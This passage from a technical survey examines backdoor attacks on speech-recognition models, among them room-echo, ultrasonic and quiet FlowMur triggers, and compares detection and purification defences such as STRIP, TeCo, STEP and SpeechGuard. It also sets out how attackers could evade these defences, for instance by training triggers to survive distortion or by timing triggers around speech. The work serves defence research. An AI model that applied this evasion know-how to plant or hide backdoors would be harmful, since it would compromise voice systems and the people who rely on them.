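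Mixing in the other speech more quietly can help only up to a point. At the 10-decibel ratio that Xin and Lv chose, the added speech has a tenth of the energy of the tested speech, which is still a hundred times the energy of FlowMur's trigger. To match the trigger's level, the defender would need a ratio of 30 decibels. Speech that faint would hardly disturb a clean recording either, so the classifier would remain certain about both clean and triggered recordings.

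## Detecting triggers by distorting the recording

STRIP adds another person's speech to a recording. A defender can also alter the recording itself, for example by making it louder, masking a short segment or adding noise, and check whether the model's prediction changes. These tests need only the model's top label.

Wang and colleagues adapted three such tests from research on images and ran them on the seven backdoored speaker-recognition models they had used for STRIP. The table gives each test's AUROC, where 50% is no better than guessing.

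| Attack | SCALE-UP | NEO | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | 50.05% | 48.91% | 8.82% |
| Natural | 50.00% | 50.14% | 10.34% |
| Ultrasonic | 49.99% | 47.27% | 85.36% |
| PBSM | 50.00% | 49.82% | 16.40% |
| JingleBack | 50.00% | 50.17% | 21.04% |
| EmoBack | 50.01% | 50.16% | 13.02% |
| TrojanRoom | 50.01% | 50.44% | 4.77% |

### SCALE-UP: changing the volume

The idea behind SCALE-UP comes from brightening pictures. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiplied every pixel value in an image and watched a backdoored classifier's confidence in its original label. Confidence fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. Their test multiplies the image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps each value at the maximum brightness, and computes

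SPC(x) = (number of multipliers n with C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of multipliers)

where C(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. An image that keeps its label in four of the five versions scores 0.8, and the defender flags images that score above a threshold.

Guo and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of a neural network, that a triggered image keeps the target label at any multiplier as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison far fewer images than that, so the evidence for the test comes mainly from the experiments.

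The cap probably causes much of the disturbance. At a multiplier of 11, every pixel value above one eleventh of the maximum is set to the maximum, which removes a lot of detail. The audio version is gentler, because Wang and colleagues multiplied the waveform by five factors between only 1.2 and 2.0, which makes the speech and the trigger louder together.

Speech models often undo even that change, because their software normalises the volume of each recording before the network receives it. Suppose the software divides a recording x by its own loudness, ‖x‖. A copy that is c times louder becomes

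cx / ‖cx‖ = x / ‖x‖

so the network gets the same numbers at every volume and can't change its label. Clean and triggered recordings then all receive the same top score, which gives an AUROC of 50%.

SCALE-UP scored above 98% on a speaker-verification model whose software doesn't normalise volume. Wang and colleagues conclude that normalisation caused the earlier failure, and the algebra supports this. But the second experiment also used a different network, dataset, task and attack, and its only trigger was a fixed tone. It is still unknown how well SCALE-UP would detect a room's echo or an emotional voice without normalisation. The echo should at least survive the test, since turning up a recording doesn't change the pattern of its echoes. It is harder to predict whether clean speech would change its label often enough to be distinguished from speech containing the trigger.

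### NEO: covering a short piece

*Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) presents NEO, a defence designed for triggers confined to one part of an image, such as a small yellow square in the corner. NEO covers different spots with a patch in the image's dominant colour until the label changes. It then pastes whatever lay under the patch onto clean images. If this changes the label of most of them, the defender has found a backdoor.

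With NEO, Udeshi and colleagues detected about 88% of triggered images on average across three backdoored models. They assumed that a small square could cover the whole trigger, and list triggers spread across the image as the method's weakness. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, found that NEO did much worse, even on images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught fewer than 30% of triggered images for most attacks.

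For audio, Wang and colleagues covered ten randomly chosen 100-millisecond pieces with noise as loud as the speech. They say this failed because the triggers (a music effect, room echo and emotional tone) run through the whole recording. Covering one piece leaves the rest of the trigger in place.

That can't be the whole explanation, because NEO also scored around 50% on the tone and the everyday sound. The length of the recordings may have played a part. The LibriSpeech clips that Chen and colleagues used ranged from 3 to about 25 seconds. A gap of 100 milliseconds removes about 3% of the shortest clip and 0.4% of the longest, so it will rarely change a recording's label unless it falls on a short trigger. The audio version also picks its pieces at random, whereas the original searches for the decisive spot and then confirms it by pasting. A fuller version might still find a short beep,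 but a recording with a room's echo has no single piece for it to find.

### TeCo: comparing kinds of damage

In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested backdoored image classifiers on increasingly damaged images. On clean images, the classifiers lost accuracy at a similar rate for most kinds of damage. On triggered images, the effect varied much more with the kind of damage. The backdoor could survive one kind at its most severe but fail as soon as another was applied.

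TeCo, a test by Liu and colleagues, applies 15 kinds of damage to an image, at five increasing severities each. For each kind, it records the first severity at which the model's label for the image changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers, and a high score suggests a trigger. With five kinds of damage, a clean image might get 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, for a score of 0.4, while a triggered image might get 6, 1, 6, 1 and 6, for a score of about 2.45. TeCo doesn't need the model's probabilities or any clean examples, and Liu and colleagues report an AUROC about 10% higher than that of earlier tests.

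On audio, with five kinds of distortion, TeCo tended to score clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones in most tests. Its AUROC of 4.77% on TrojanRoom means that a clean recording had a more suspicious score than a triggered one about 95 times in 100. TeCo therefore separated the two groups very well, but in the wrong direction. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have given an AUROC of 95.23%.

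Reversing the rule would fail on the Ultrasonic attack, where TeCo's original rule worked and the reversed score would be 14.64%. A high tone plausibly behaves as the image triggers did. It survives added noise but disappears when a low-pass filter or a lower sampling rate removes the highest frequencies. Flagging unusually high or low scores might work on all seven attacks, but the defender would then need clean recordings to learn which scores are normal.

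A low score can occur either because a label never changes, which gives severities of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, or because it changes at the slightest damage of any kind, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets have a standard deviation of zero. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, that the damage disrupts clean speech more than it disrupts the triggers, although their own detector is based on nearly the opposite idea.

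### How STEP combines distortion with mixing

STEP looks for two kinds of unusual behaviour. The first, which STRIP also looks for, is a label that stays the same when the defender mixes in other speech. The second is a label that changes when the defender alters the acoustics but leaves the words and the voice recognisable, which Wang and colleagues expect to disable many triggers. They took this second idea partly from the room trigger, which they say fails when the acoustic environment changes.

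To test a recording, STEP first makes 11 distorted copies. The distortions are added noise, room echo, echo reduction, resampling, low-pass filtering and a change of speed, some at more than one setting. STEP marks each copy 1 if its label differs from the original's and 0 if it doesn't. These 11 digits make up the recording's distortion profile.

STEP then mixes the recording with clean speech in three proportions, using five random clips for each. For each proportion, it records the share of mixes that changed the label. If the label changed in none of the mixes at the mildest proportion, two at the next and all five at the strongest, the recording's mixing profile would be (0, 0.4, 1).

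STEP checks only whether the label changed, so the same procedure works for spoken commands, speaker identities and yes-or-no verification decisions. For transcription models, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing transcripts by the share of characters that differ, but haven't tested this.

STEP learns what clean profiles look like and flags departures from them. It trains two one-class support vector machines, one on the distortion profiles and one on the mixing profiles. Each learns a boundary with most of the clean profiles on one side, and the chosen setting lets roughly 5% fall on the other. STEP rescales the two suspicion scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

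s = (1 − β)s_P + βs_B, with β = (1/σ_B²) / (1/σ_P² + 1/σ_B²)

Here s_P is the distortion score, s_B is the mixing score, and σ_P² and σ_B² are their variances on clean recordings. If the variances are 0.04 and 0.01, β is 0.8 and the mixing score gets four fifths of the weight.

Inverse-variance weighting has the advantage of needing no attack examples, but it gives more weight to scores that vary less on clean speech, and those scores may be useless. For example, the SCALE-UP score hardly varies on a normalised model, so it would get almost all of the weight. STEP's two scores are both informative, but the weighting doesn't depend on which one suits the attack in progress.

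### What STEP catches

STEP had the best average of the five detectors in the comparison, with an AUROC of 97.92% and an equal error rate of 4.54%.

| Attack | AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SineTone | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Natural | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Ultrasonic | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| PBSM | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| JingleBack | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| EmoBack | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| TrojanRoom | 95.67% | 7.53% |

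STRIP also detected the added sounds well, and on Natural its equal error rate was slightly lower than STEP's. STEP's improvement came on the transformation triggers, TrojanRoom and EmoBack, where it cut the equal error rate from about 30% to about 7%. A voice assistant that rejected 7.53% of clean recordings would still turn away about one command in 13.

Wang and colleagues also ran each half of STEP on its own. These are the AUROCs for three of the attacks:

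| Attack | Mixing alone | Distortion alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | 99.84% | 89.52% | 99.97% |
| EmoBack | 56.61% | 94.37% | 97.65% |
| TrojanRoom | 58.13% | 94.04% | 95.67% |

Nearly all of the gain on the emotional voice and room triggers comes from the distortions. Mixing alone performs close to chance on these triggers, well below STRIP's 76%, although STRIP also works by mixing. STRIP uses the model's probabilities, so it can detect a small loss of confidence even when the predicted label stays the same. Combining distortion and mixing raised the AUROC in all three cases, but it didn't help at every threshold. On TrojanRoom, the equal error rate was 6.56% with distortion alone and 7.53% with both.

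To see whether STEP depends on one network, Wang and colleagues kept its settings fixed and retrained only the two clean-speech detectors. On ECAPA-TDNN, another speaker-recognition network, the average AUROC was 98.32%. When they kept the original type of network but switched the task to spoken commands, it was 97.5%. When they changed both the task and the network, it fell to 92.6% on a convolutional network and 91.5% on a recurrent one, with equal error rates of 10.6% and 11.7%, both more than twice the average in the main experiment. On the verification model with the fixed tone, STEP scored 99.8%.

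They also tested STEP on triggered clips played through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded on three phones. They made 180 recordings, ten for each combination of three attacks, two tasks and three phones. For speaker recognition, every recording fooled the model. For command recognition, the everyday sound always worked, the tone worked 90% of the time and TrojanRoom worked 93.3% of the time. STEP flagged every recording on which the attack succeeded, or about 175 of the 180 by these percentages.

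However, all 180 recordings carried a trigger, so a detector that flagged anything played through a loudspeaker would have done equally well. Ruling that out would require playing clean clips in the same room and counting the false alarms.

### The room trigger in its own paper

Distortion seems to help most against TrojanRoom, which its designers also tested. Chen and colleagues presented the attack at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They assumed that the attacker can't bring in equipment to measure the target room's echo, and instead notes the room's dimensions, its wall materials and where the voice assistant stands. A generative neural network uses this description to produce artificial impulse responses that resemble the real room's.

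The attacker adds these echoes to the clips to be poisoned, which all come from one command or one speaker. The poisoned clips go in when developers add echoes from many rooms to their training data, a routine step that helps the model work in real rooms. The clean clips therefore carry other rooms' echoes with correct labels, which should teach the network to treat only the chosen room's echoes as the trigger.

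In tests of six systems using recordings played in five rooms, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on commands and more than 97% on speaker recognition, and lowered benign accuracy by less than three percentage points. When five volunteers spoke live instead, average success ranged across systems from 43% to 95% for commands and from 86% to 100% for speaker recognition.

The trigger is specific to its room. Chen and colleagues measured the impulse responses of ten rooms and tested models poisoned for one room on speech with the echo of another. In the intended room, the attack succeeded at least 89.0% of the time. In a room of similar size and materials, the success rate fell to between 36.7% and 68.8% for command recognition and between 41.7% and 91.7% for speaker recognition. In dissimilar rooms it never exceeded 43%, and for speaker recognition it was often zero. Even in the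 intended room, moving the desks or rearranging the whole layout cut the success rate sharply, while adding or removing chairs made little difference.

Ordinary filtering weakened the attack much less. Chen and colleagues kept a progressively narrower band of frequencies, ending at 0.5–3 kHz, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time on commands and 99% on speakers. Lower sampling rates and coarser rounding of the waveform weakened the attack, but they also made the model worse at clean speech. Converting the audio to a mel spectrogram and back left the attack with a success rate of 73.25% on commands and hardly affected speaker recognition.

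Echo cancellation, which estimates a room's echo and subtracts it, was more promising. It cut the attack's success considerably and left benign accuracy steady when the clean speech came from close to the microphone. When ordinary users also spoke from across the room, benign accuracy fell. The method needs a copy of the speech from before the room added its echo, which a voice assistant doesn't have.

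Several defences that work on the model or its training data failed too:

- Chen and colleagues pruned the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer and then fine-tuned the network. Attack success and benign accuracy both stayed high until no neurons were left in that layer, which suggests that the backdoor and the normal task share neurons.
- They used spectral signatures, a method that looks for training clips with unusual internal representations, and discarded the 15% with the highest scores. This removed 1.2% of the poisoned clips for commands and 18.9% for speakers. Discarding clips at random would have removed about 15%.
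- They tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small added pattern that switches the model's label. Its anomaly score for the poisoned command model was 1.94, just below the alarm level of 2. Its search is for something added to the input, and an echo is a poor match for that.

Adding a replay detector in front of the model doesn't help much either, because the attacker speaks live instead of playing a recording. Two such detectors had equal error rates of 42% and 39% on live TrojanRoom speech, compared with 19% and 13% on a standard set of replayed recordings.

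### Do the triggers break or survive?

Wang and colleagues say that TeCo fails because triggers survive its distortions, and that STEP works because triggers stop working under the distortions it uses. Both claims could be true if STEP's distortions disrupt triggers that TeCo's don't. The room trigger survives a band-pass filter but stops working in another room, so it might survive TeCo's five kinds of distortion and still stop working when STEP adds a new echo.

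The loudspeaker test makes this less likely. Clips that already carried the TrojanRoom echo also picked up the meeting room's echo, and the attack still worked on all of the speaker-recognition recordings and 93.3% of the commands. The phones may have been close enough to the loudspeaker to record little extra echo, but if a second echo reliably broke the trigger, the attack should have failed more often. The changed-room results of Chen and colleagues don't contradict this, because those tests replaced one room's echo with another's instead of adding a second echo to the first.

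The training procedure also helps the triggers survive distortion. Wang and colleagues inserted them before the usual data augmentation, which for speech commonly adds noise and room echoes. If theirs did, the network was trained on distorted triggers throughout and could have learned to recognise them in that form.

Distortion alone detected the tone trigger with an AUROC of 89.52%, although a steady tone has no obvious reason to fail more often than speech when the recording gets noisier or more echoey. But if the distortions often change the label of clean speech, a recording that keeps its label through all of them would look unusual.

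STEP's detector can flag a recording for changing its label too seldom, but not for changing it too often. It is a one-class support vector machine with a linear kernel, which gives a profile f the value w·f and treats low values as abnormal. The weights w are a sum of clean training profiles, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Since the profiles contain only zeros and ones, none of the weights can be negative, so an extra label change can never lower w·f.

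If STEP uses the raw profiles, as its published algorithm indicates, then its result of 94.04% on TrojanRoom means triggered recordings kept their labels more often than clean ones. That would agree with the backwards TeCo scores and Wang and colleagues' explanation of them, but it would contradict their explanation of STEP. The code may centre the profiles first or reverse a sign, and either could change the conclusion. Publishing how often each distortion changed the labels of clean and triggered recordings would settle the question.

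STEP's detection scores hold whichever explanation is right. But they aren't evidence that noise, filtering or a new echo will disable a trigger, since the triggers may stand out because they survive all three.

### Attacks outside the comparison

The seven attacks don't include FlowMur, the very quiet, computer-tuned sound that STRIP failed to detect. STEP's mixing half relies on the same assumption as STRIP, so detecting FlowMur would probably depend on the distortions. If noise or filtering easily disrupts FlowMur's sound, and STEP in practice flags only labels that are too stable, both halves could miss it.

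The perfect score on the Ultrasonic attack doesn't apply to true ultrasound, because the recordings were sampled at 16 kHz. A 21 kHz sine wave generated at that rate has the same samples as a 5 kHz one, except possibly for a difference in phase, so the models received an audible tone whatever frequency Wang and colleagues chose. When Chen and colleagues ran physical tests with a real 21 kHz trigger, it lost much of its effect.

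Nobody has tested STEP against an attacker who knows how it works. Wang and colleagues leave this open but expect evasion to be hard. They argue that a trigger must be present throughout the signal to survive distortion. It should then dominate when the defender mixes in other speech, so the mixing half of STEP would catch it. Their own results include a counterexample, TrojanRoom, which uses a room's echo as the trigger. The echo affects every moment of a recording and survives severe filtering, yet the mixing half scored only 58.13% on it.

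An attacker can also shape how a backdoor responds to distortion. They could add training clips that contain the trigger, distort them in some of the 11 ways and label them correctly. The network might then learn to drop the target label about as often as it drops the right label on clean speech, so the distortion profile would reveal little. Liu and colleagues built attacks against TeCo on images and concluded that attacks using existing triggers would have difficulty avoiding the pattern it detects. Given how TeCo behaved on speech, their conclusion offers little reassurance for audio.

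## Removing added sounds with filters and time-frequency masks

STRIP and STEP can only flag a suspicious recording. If the system rejects it, the speaker has to repeat the command, even when the alarm was false. Removing the trigger would let the system accept the recording. An additive trigger d turns the speech x into y = x + d, so subtracting d from y would recover the speech exactly.

In practice the defender doesn't know what sound was added, so the usual methods remove parts of the recording that speech doesn't need, such as very high frequencies or the pauses between words. These methods work on triggers that stay within those parts.

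### Low-pass filtering and resampling

A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a chosen cutoff and suppresses those above it. Converting a recording to a lower sampling rate also removes high frequencies. A proper converter first applies a low-pass filter, called an anti-aliasing filter, to remove frequencies the new rate can't represent.

*Can You Hear It?* adds a 21 kHz tone to clips sampled at 44.1 kHz. If the defender resamples such a clip to 16 kHz, the anti-aliasing filter suppresses everything above 8 kHz, including the tone. The speech loses nothing, because these clips had a sampling rate of 16 kHz before the attackers raised it.

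Without the filter, the tone would survive in another form. Suppose that the converter simply reads the waveform 16,000 times a second. At reading n, the tone has the value

sin(2π × 21,000 × n/16,000) = sin(2π × 5,000 × n/16,000 + 2πn) = sin(2π × 5,000 × n/16,000)

because adding whole turns to an angle doesn't change its sine. The readings are those of an audible 5 kHz tone. Engineers call this aliasing. A network that learned to respond to 21 kHz might ignore a tone at 5 kHz. But if the developer also converts the training data without a filter, the network learns the 5 kHz tone, and the attacker's 21 kHz sound will trigger the backdoor whenever incoming audio goes through the same faulty conversion. If the developer filters the training data properly, the poisoned clips lose the tone and become a few ordinary clips with wrong labels.

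Koffas and colleagues say that a low-pass filter, like a low sampling rate, could make their attack ineffective, but they tested no defences. They add that a software filter might take too long to run on a device with strict timing limits, and that a hardware filter would interfere with uses that need the highest frequencies, such as classifying music by genre. Neither problem matters much for speech recognition at the usual 16 kHz sampling rate. Lan and colleagues note that speech recognition systems commonly include low-pass filters, which easily remove ultrasound. According to *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Qiang Liu and colleagues, who designed a backdoor triggered by background noise, demonstrated that such a filter disables ultrasonic triggers.

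A filter may still leave a trace of the trigger. When Koffas and colleagues played a poisoned file loudly, they could hear a faint click where the tone began. A tone that starts abruptly produces a short burst of many frequencies, which would explain the click. The lower frequencies in that burst would pass through the filter. They are probably too weak to activate a backdoor trained on the steady tone, though nobody seems to have tested this.

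More seriously, a digital filter acts too late if the microphone's distortion has already turned ultrasound into a lower-frequency sound. *Hidden in Plain Sound* describes a backdoor by Zheng and colleagues that relies on this effect. They poisoned the training data with the audible-range sound that a microphone produces when it picks up a particular ultrasonic signal. People in the room hear nothing, but the recording contains a trigger that a filter set at 8 kHz leaves in place. However, according to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, attacks of this type require ultrasonic transducers, and long-range ones need a large, powerful speaker. One such attack, which sent voice commands, worked from 12 feet away.

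A low-pass filter that removes a trigger within the range of speech also removes some of the speech. A cutoff at 5 kHz would remove a 6 kHz tone, but also much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from other consonants. A whistle or a car horn overlaps with speech so much that no cutoff separates them. *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that filtering and resampling can disrupt triggers but may also harm the recognition of ordinary speech.

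### Cutting out sounds between words

Voice-activity detection divides a recording into short chunks, estimates how likely each one is to contain speech, and discards those that score too low. Speech systems already use it to avoid processing silence. As a defence, it could remove a whistle or a horn that sounds before or after the words, whatever its frequency.

*Hidden in Plain Sound* tested this on the smallest version of Whisper. Seven people recorded 100 instructions for a robotic vehicle. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack inserted sounds that might occur in a factory, placing them before the speech in half of the poisoned clips and after it in the other half. Each of the five backdoored models had a different trigger: a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, or a forklift's reversing alarm with two or three beeps.

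The defence ran Silero, a freely available voice-activity detector, on chunks of 512 or 1,024 samples, which last 32 or 64 milliseconds at 16 kHz. It first turned the volume down, because in early trials this lowered Silero's scores for non-speech sounds while leaving its scores for speech about the same. It then discarded the low-scoring chunks, joined the rest, and restored the volume before passing the recording to Whisper.

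This almost eliminated the attacks that used the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. The horn and the alarms were harder to remove, particularly when they came after the speech or while people were talking in the background. In the worst case, a horn after the speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%.

The paper's hypothesis is that Silero takes earlier chunks into account when it scores a new one. After a long sentence, it is therefore more likely to score the next sound as speech, and part of the horn gets through. This fits the finding that the same triggers were easier to remove when they came first. An attacker who can choose when to play the sound would do best to play it just after somebody finishes a command.

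The defence also removes some speech. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, was 1% without the defence, 4% at the settings the paper recommends and 9.5% at the harshest settings. An error rate of 4% may be tolerable for dictation, but it could cause a robot to misinterpret many instructions. Silero and Whisper together still took less time than the recording lasted, so speed was not an obstacle.

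Voice-activity detection is little use against a sound that overlaps with speech, because discarding the chunk would discard the speech too. A tone or noise that lasts for the whole clip, like several triggers in the STRIP experiments, would stay in every chunk the detector keeps. Koffas and colleagues also split a short pulse into five pieces spread across the clip, which often made the attack more effective. A detector might remove the pieces at either end, but it would keep any that fell within the word.

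*Hidden in Plain Sound* discusses PaddingBack, an attack on speaker recognition that uses short stretches of inserted silence as its trigger. Its designers tried two voice-activity detectors, one of them Silero, and neither stopped the attack, which is surprising because such detectors are built to discard silence. They gave few details of the detectors' settings, which the Whisper experiments show can matter a great deal.

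### How SpeechGuard masks a trigger

A time-frequency mask can remove a trigger that plays during speech if the trigger and the speech occupy different frequencies at that moment. SpeechGuard uses its mixing test, S-STRIP, to find suspicious recordings, then masks them and passes them to the classifier.

The masking works on the recording's spectrogram, cell by cell. If the defender knew how much of the energy in each cell came from the speech, X, and how much from the trigger, N, the choice would be simple. The ideal binary mask keeps the cells in which speech is stronger:

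M(t, f) = 1 if |X(t, f)|² > |N(t, f)|², and 0 otherwise

Multiplying the spectrogram by this mask leaves the cells marked 1 unchanged and silences those marked 0.

Suppose a recording is divided into two time slots and two frequency bands, giving four cells. The speech has 12 units of energy, mostly in the low band. The attacker adds 12 units of trigger energy, either as a tone confined to the high band or as noise spread evenly over all four cells.

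| Cell | Speech energy | Tone energy | Mask for the tone | Noise energy | Mask for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band, first slot | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Low band, second slot | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| High band, first slot | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| High band, second slot | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With the tone, the mask removes all the trigger and keeps 11 of the 12 units of speech. With the noise, it keeps only 9, and the second half of the word disappears. The mask also leaves 3 units of noise in the first cell, because it can't separate two sounds within a cell. The triggers have equal energy, so the difference comes entirely from how widely that energy is spread.

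A real defender has only the combined recording, so they can't compute this mask. Xin and Lv therefore train a neural network, which they call an autoencoder, to predict it. The network has three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each. It takes in five neighbouring time slots at once, since speech carries over from one slot to the next, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each cell. Training minimises the average squared difference between these numbers and the ideal mask.

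SpeechGuard purifies a recording by multiplying its spectrogram by the predicted mask, cell by cell. The result gives the strength of each frequency at each moment, but turning it back into sound also requires the phase, which describes where each frequency is in its cycle. SpeechGuard therefore combines the masked strengths with the phase of each time slot, then applies an inverse transform to produce a waveform that the classifier can process as usual.

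Xin and Lv also tried training the network on a soft mask, which turns cells down in proportion to the trigger's share of the energy. In the simplest version, the second low-band cell in the noise example would get a weight of 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, instead of 0. This keeps more of the word, but also some of the trigger. Across four backdoored models, the binary mask reduced the attack success rate more than the soft mask did and gave more accurate predictions. Xin and Lv suggest that a backdoored model responds more strongly to any remaining trigger than to the speech, so keeping more speech doesn't help.

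### What the masks achieved

The purification tests used the same kinds of trigger, datasets and networks as the S-STRIP tests. Before purification, the attacks succeeded on 97.95% to 99.98% of triggered clips. The table gives the results after purification, and its last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when Xin and Lv purified 1,000 clean clips with the same mask network.

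| Dataset and network | Trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy on purified triggered clips | Accuracy on purified clean clips | Loss on clean clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, convolutional | Random noise | 2.27% | 61.09% | 60.44% | 36.46 |
| | Environmental sound | 4.11% | 86.98% | 86.39% | 10.59 |
| | 6 kHz tone | 2.66% | 94.07% | 93.90% | 3.25 |
| Speech Commands, recurrent | Random noise | 1.15% | 61.21% | 60.42% | 31.75 |
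| | Environmental sound | 1.49% | 86.37% | 85.64% | 7.76 |
| | 6 kHz tone | 1.08% | 95.18% | 95.05% | 0.63 |
| AudioMNIST, convolutional | Random noise | 0.76% | 86.98% | 85.87% | 14.10 |
| | Environmental sound | 6.46% | 91.60% | 90.90% | 9.05 |
| | 6 kHz tone | 9.38% | 91.32% | 90.87% | 9.05 |
| AudioMNIST, recurrent | Random noise | 2.91% | 72.65% | 71.45% | 28.38 |
| | Environmental sound | 0.35% | 93.27% | 92.87% | 5.90 |
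| | 6 kHz tone | 7.14% | 93.13% | 92.80% | 7.00 |

The attack success rate fell from about 99% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. Even a rate of 9.4% may not mean that the trigger still works. For the tone on AudioMNIST, the attack success rate and the accuracy add up to slightly more than 100% on both networks. Unless Xin and Lv measured the two rates on different clips, some clips must count towards both. That can happen only if the test includes real recordings of the target digit, which count as successful attacks when the network classifies them correctly.

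How well the classifier recognised the word afterwards depended heavily on the trigger. On Speech Commands, accuracy was about 61% for the noise, 87% for the environmental sound and 94% to 95% for the tone. Xin and Lv attribute this to how widely the trigger's energy is spread, as in the four-cell example. Noise covers the whole spectrogram and is stronger than the quieter parts of the word, so the mask removes those parts. The tone occupies a thin horizontal line at a frequency where most speech sounds are weak. The energy of a sound such as a whistle is spread more widely than the tone's but less widely than the noise's.

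The 6 kHz tone that Xin and Lv call ultrasonic is audible, and it is harder to remove than real ultrasound because it shares its frequency with some speech. The result is evidence that a mask can remove a narrow tone from within the speech range, where a low-pass filter would also remove useful speech. A 21 kHz tone doesn't need a mask, since ordinary resampling removes it.

### What the mask network removes from clean speech

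After purification, the accuracies on clean and triggered clips were within 1.2 percentage points of each other in all twelve cases, and the triggered clips always scored slightly higher. The network seems to remove much the same cells from every recording. If it removed cells only when it found the trigger in them, clean speech should have passed through with little damage. The figures fit better with a fixed filter shaped to suit one trigger than with the interpretation of Xin and Lv, who take the modest losses on clean clips as a sign that the network accurately identifies the trigger.

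The loss matters less if only recordings flagged by S-STRIP go through the mask. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the worst loss in the table, 36.46 points, would apply to one clean recording in a hundred and lower overall accuracy by about 0.4 points. But triggered recordings that S-STRIP misses would never reach the mask. For the environmental sound on the recurrent Speech Commands network, S-STRIP missed 16.10% of triggered clips at that setting. The attack would succeed on nearly all of those and on 1.49% of the rest, for an overall success rate of about 17%. Raising the false rejection rate to 5% would lower the attack success rate to about 8%.

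Training the mask network is a bigger problem. Xin and Lv trained it on 100 triggered clips that S-STRIP had caught, and computed the ideal mask for each by comparing it with a corresponding clean clip. A real defender would have the triggered recording but no clean copy of it. Xin and Lv say the clean clip typically comes from the same label, which might mean another recording of the same word. But two people saying "left" differ in pitch, timing and loudness, so comparing their recordings would not isolate the trigger. The defender would also have to identify the word by listening, because the backdoored model outputs the attacker's label.

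Collecting 100 triggered clips could also be difficult, because most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If one recording in 10,000 carries the trigger and the false rejection rate is 1%, only about one in 100 flagged recordings would contain the trigger. Someone would have to find the real cases among the false alarms, and by then they would probably know what the trigger sounds like.

A defender who had isolated a fixed trigger could make up for the missing clean copies by adding the trigger to their own clean recordings, producing as many matched pairs as they liked. Xin and Lv don't try this, and the resulting network would again be suited to one known trigger. For a steady tone, a simple filter that removes a narrow band around 6 kHz might work as well as the mask, but they don't compare the two.

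Very quiet triggers would be difficult to remove even with a perfect mask. FlowMur's sound has a thousandth of the energy of the speech, so in many cells the speech would be stronger and the mask would keep both. The mask would remove the trigger only from pauses and from frequencies that the voice isn't using at that moment. No one has tested whether the remainder would set off the backdoor. SpeechGuard might never apply the mask, because FlowMur's recordings passed STRIP.

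### Enhancement models that carry their own backdoor

Instead of training a mask, a defender could use a ready-made speech-enhancement model. These models learn to remove noise by training on many pairs of noisy and clean recordings, so they don't need examples of the trigger. But they can contain backdoors themselves. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) poisoned 10% of the training pairs so that the model would clean up noisy speech as usual but output silence when the speech was already clean. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on four models and two datasets. Ordinary phone recordings of 60 voices in a quiet room triggered the backdoor every time on one model and 96.7% of the time on another.

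The trigger in this attack is the absence of noise, so filters have no added sound to remove. Zhou and colleagues put four filters in front of one of the backdoored speech enhancement models. With a low-pass filter, the attack still succeeded 99.88% of the time, and the quality score of the enhanced speech fell by 15%. A Wiener filter, which suppresses frequencies where it estimates that noise dominates, was the most effective. It reduced the attack success rate to 44.42%, and quality fell by 4%. Because enhancement models can themselves be backdoored, a defender who puts one from an untrusted source in front of a speech recogniser may add a second backdoor while trying to disable the first.

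### The "filter" in the FlowMur tests

Lan and colleagues report that FlowMur resists filters, but the filter they tested deletes randomly chosen samples from the waveform rather than removing frequencies. For a recording with s samples and a filter ratio f, it removes f·s samples. This is meant to disrupt a trigger while reducing quality too little to change the label of clean speech.

Deleting more samples lowered the attack success rate of FlowMur and of the two whistle attacks used for comparison, with FlowMur's falling most slowly. Deleting enough samples stopped FlowMur but also made the model much worse at recognising clean speech. The FlowMur paper concludes that a defender would have to trade benign accuracy for security.

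Random deletion affects the speech and the trigger in the same way, so some trade-off is to be expected. If the defender deletes a tenth of the samples and joins the rest, a one-second clip shrinks to 0.9 seconds and all its frequencies rise by about 11% on average. The uneven gaps also add noise across the spectrum. A low-pass filter or a mask can leave the speech nearly intact where the trigger doesn't overlap it. The random-deletion test therefore doesn't show whether such a filter could remove FlowMur's sound, which would depend on that sound's frequencies.

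## Why filters fail when the trigger transforms the whole recording

A filter or mask can remove an added sound when the speech and the trigger are strongest in different parts of the recording. A trigger that transforms the whole recording changes the speech itself, so there is no separate part to filter out. To remove the trigger, the defender has to reverse the transformation, which requires knowing what it was.

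### Subtracting a sound and reversing an echo

With an additive trigger, the cell of the spectrogram at time t and frequency f contains

Y(t, f) = X(t, f) + D(t, f)

where X is the speech and D is the trigger. Where the speech is silent, X is zero and the cell contains only the trigger, so deleting it costs nothing. Where the speech is weak, deleting the cell costs little.

A room's echo acts differently. The microphone records y = h ∗ x, and convolution in time is multiplication in frequency. For the spectrum of the whole recording, this gives

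Y(f) = H(f)X(f)

Y is zero at every frequency where X is zero, so no frequency contains the trigger alone. Deleting a frequency removes speech and trigger together, and H still multiplies every frequency the defender keeps.

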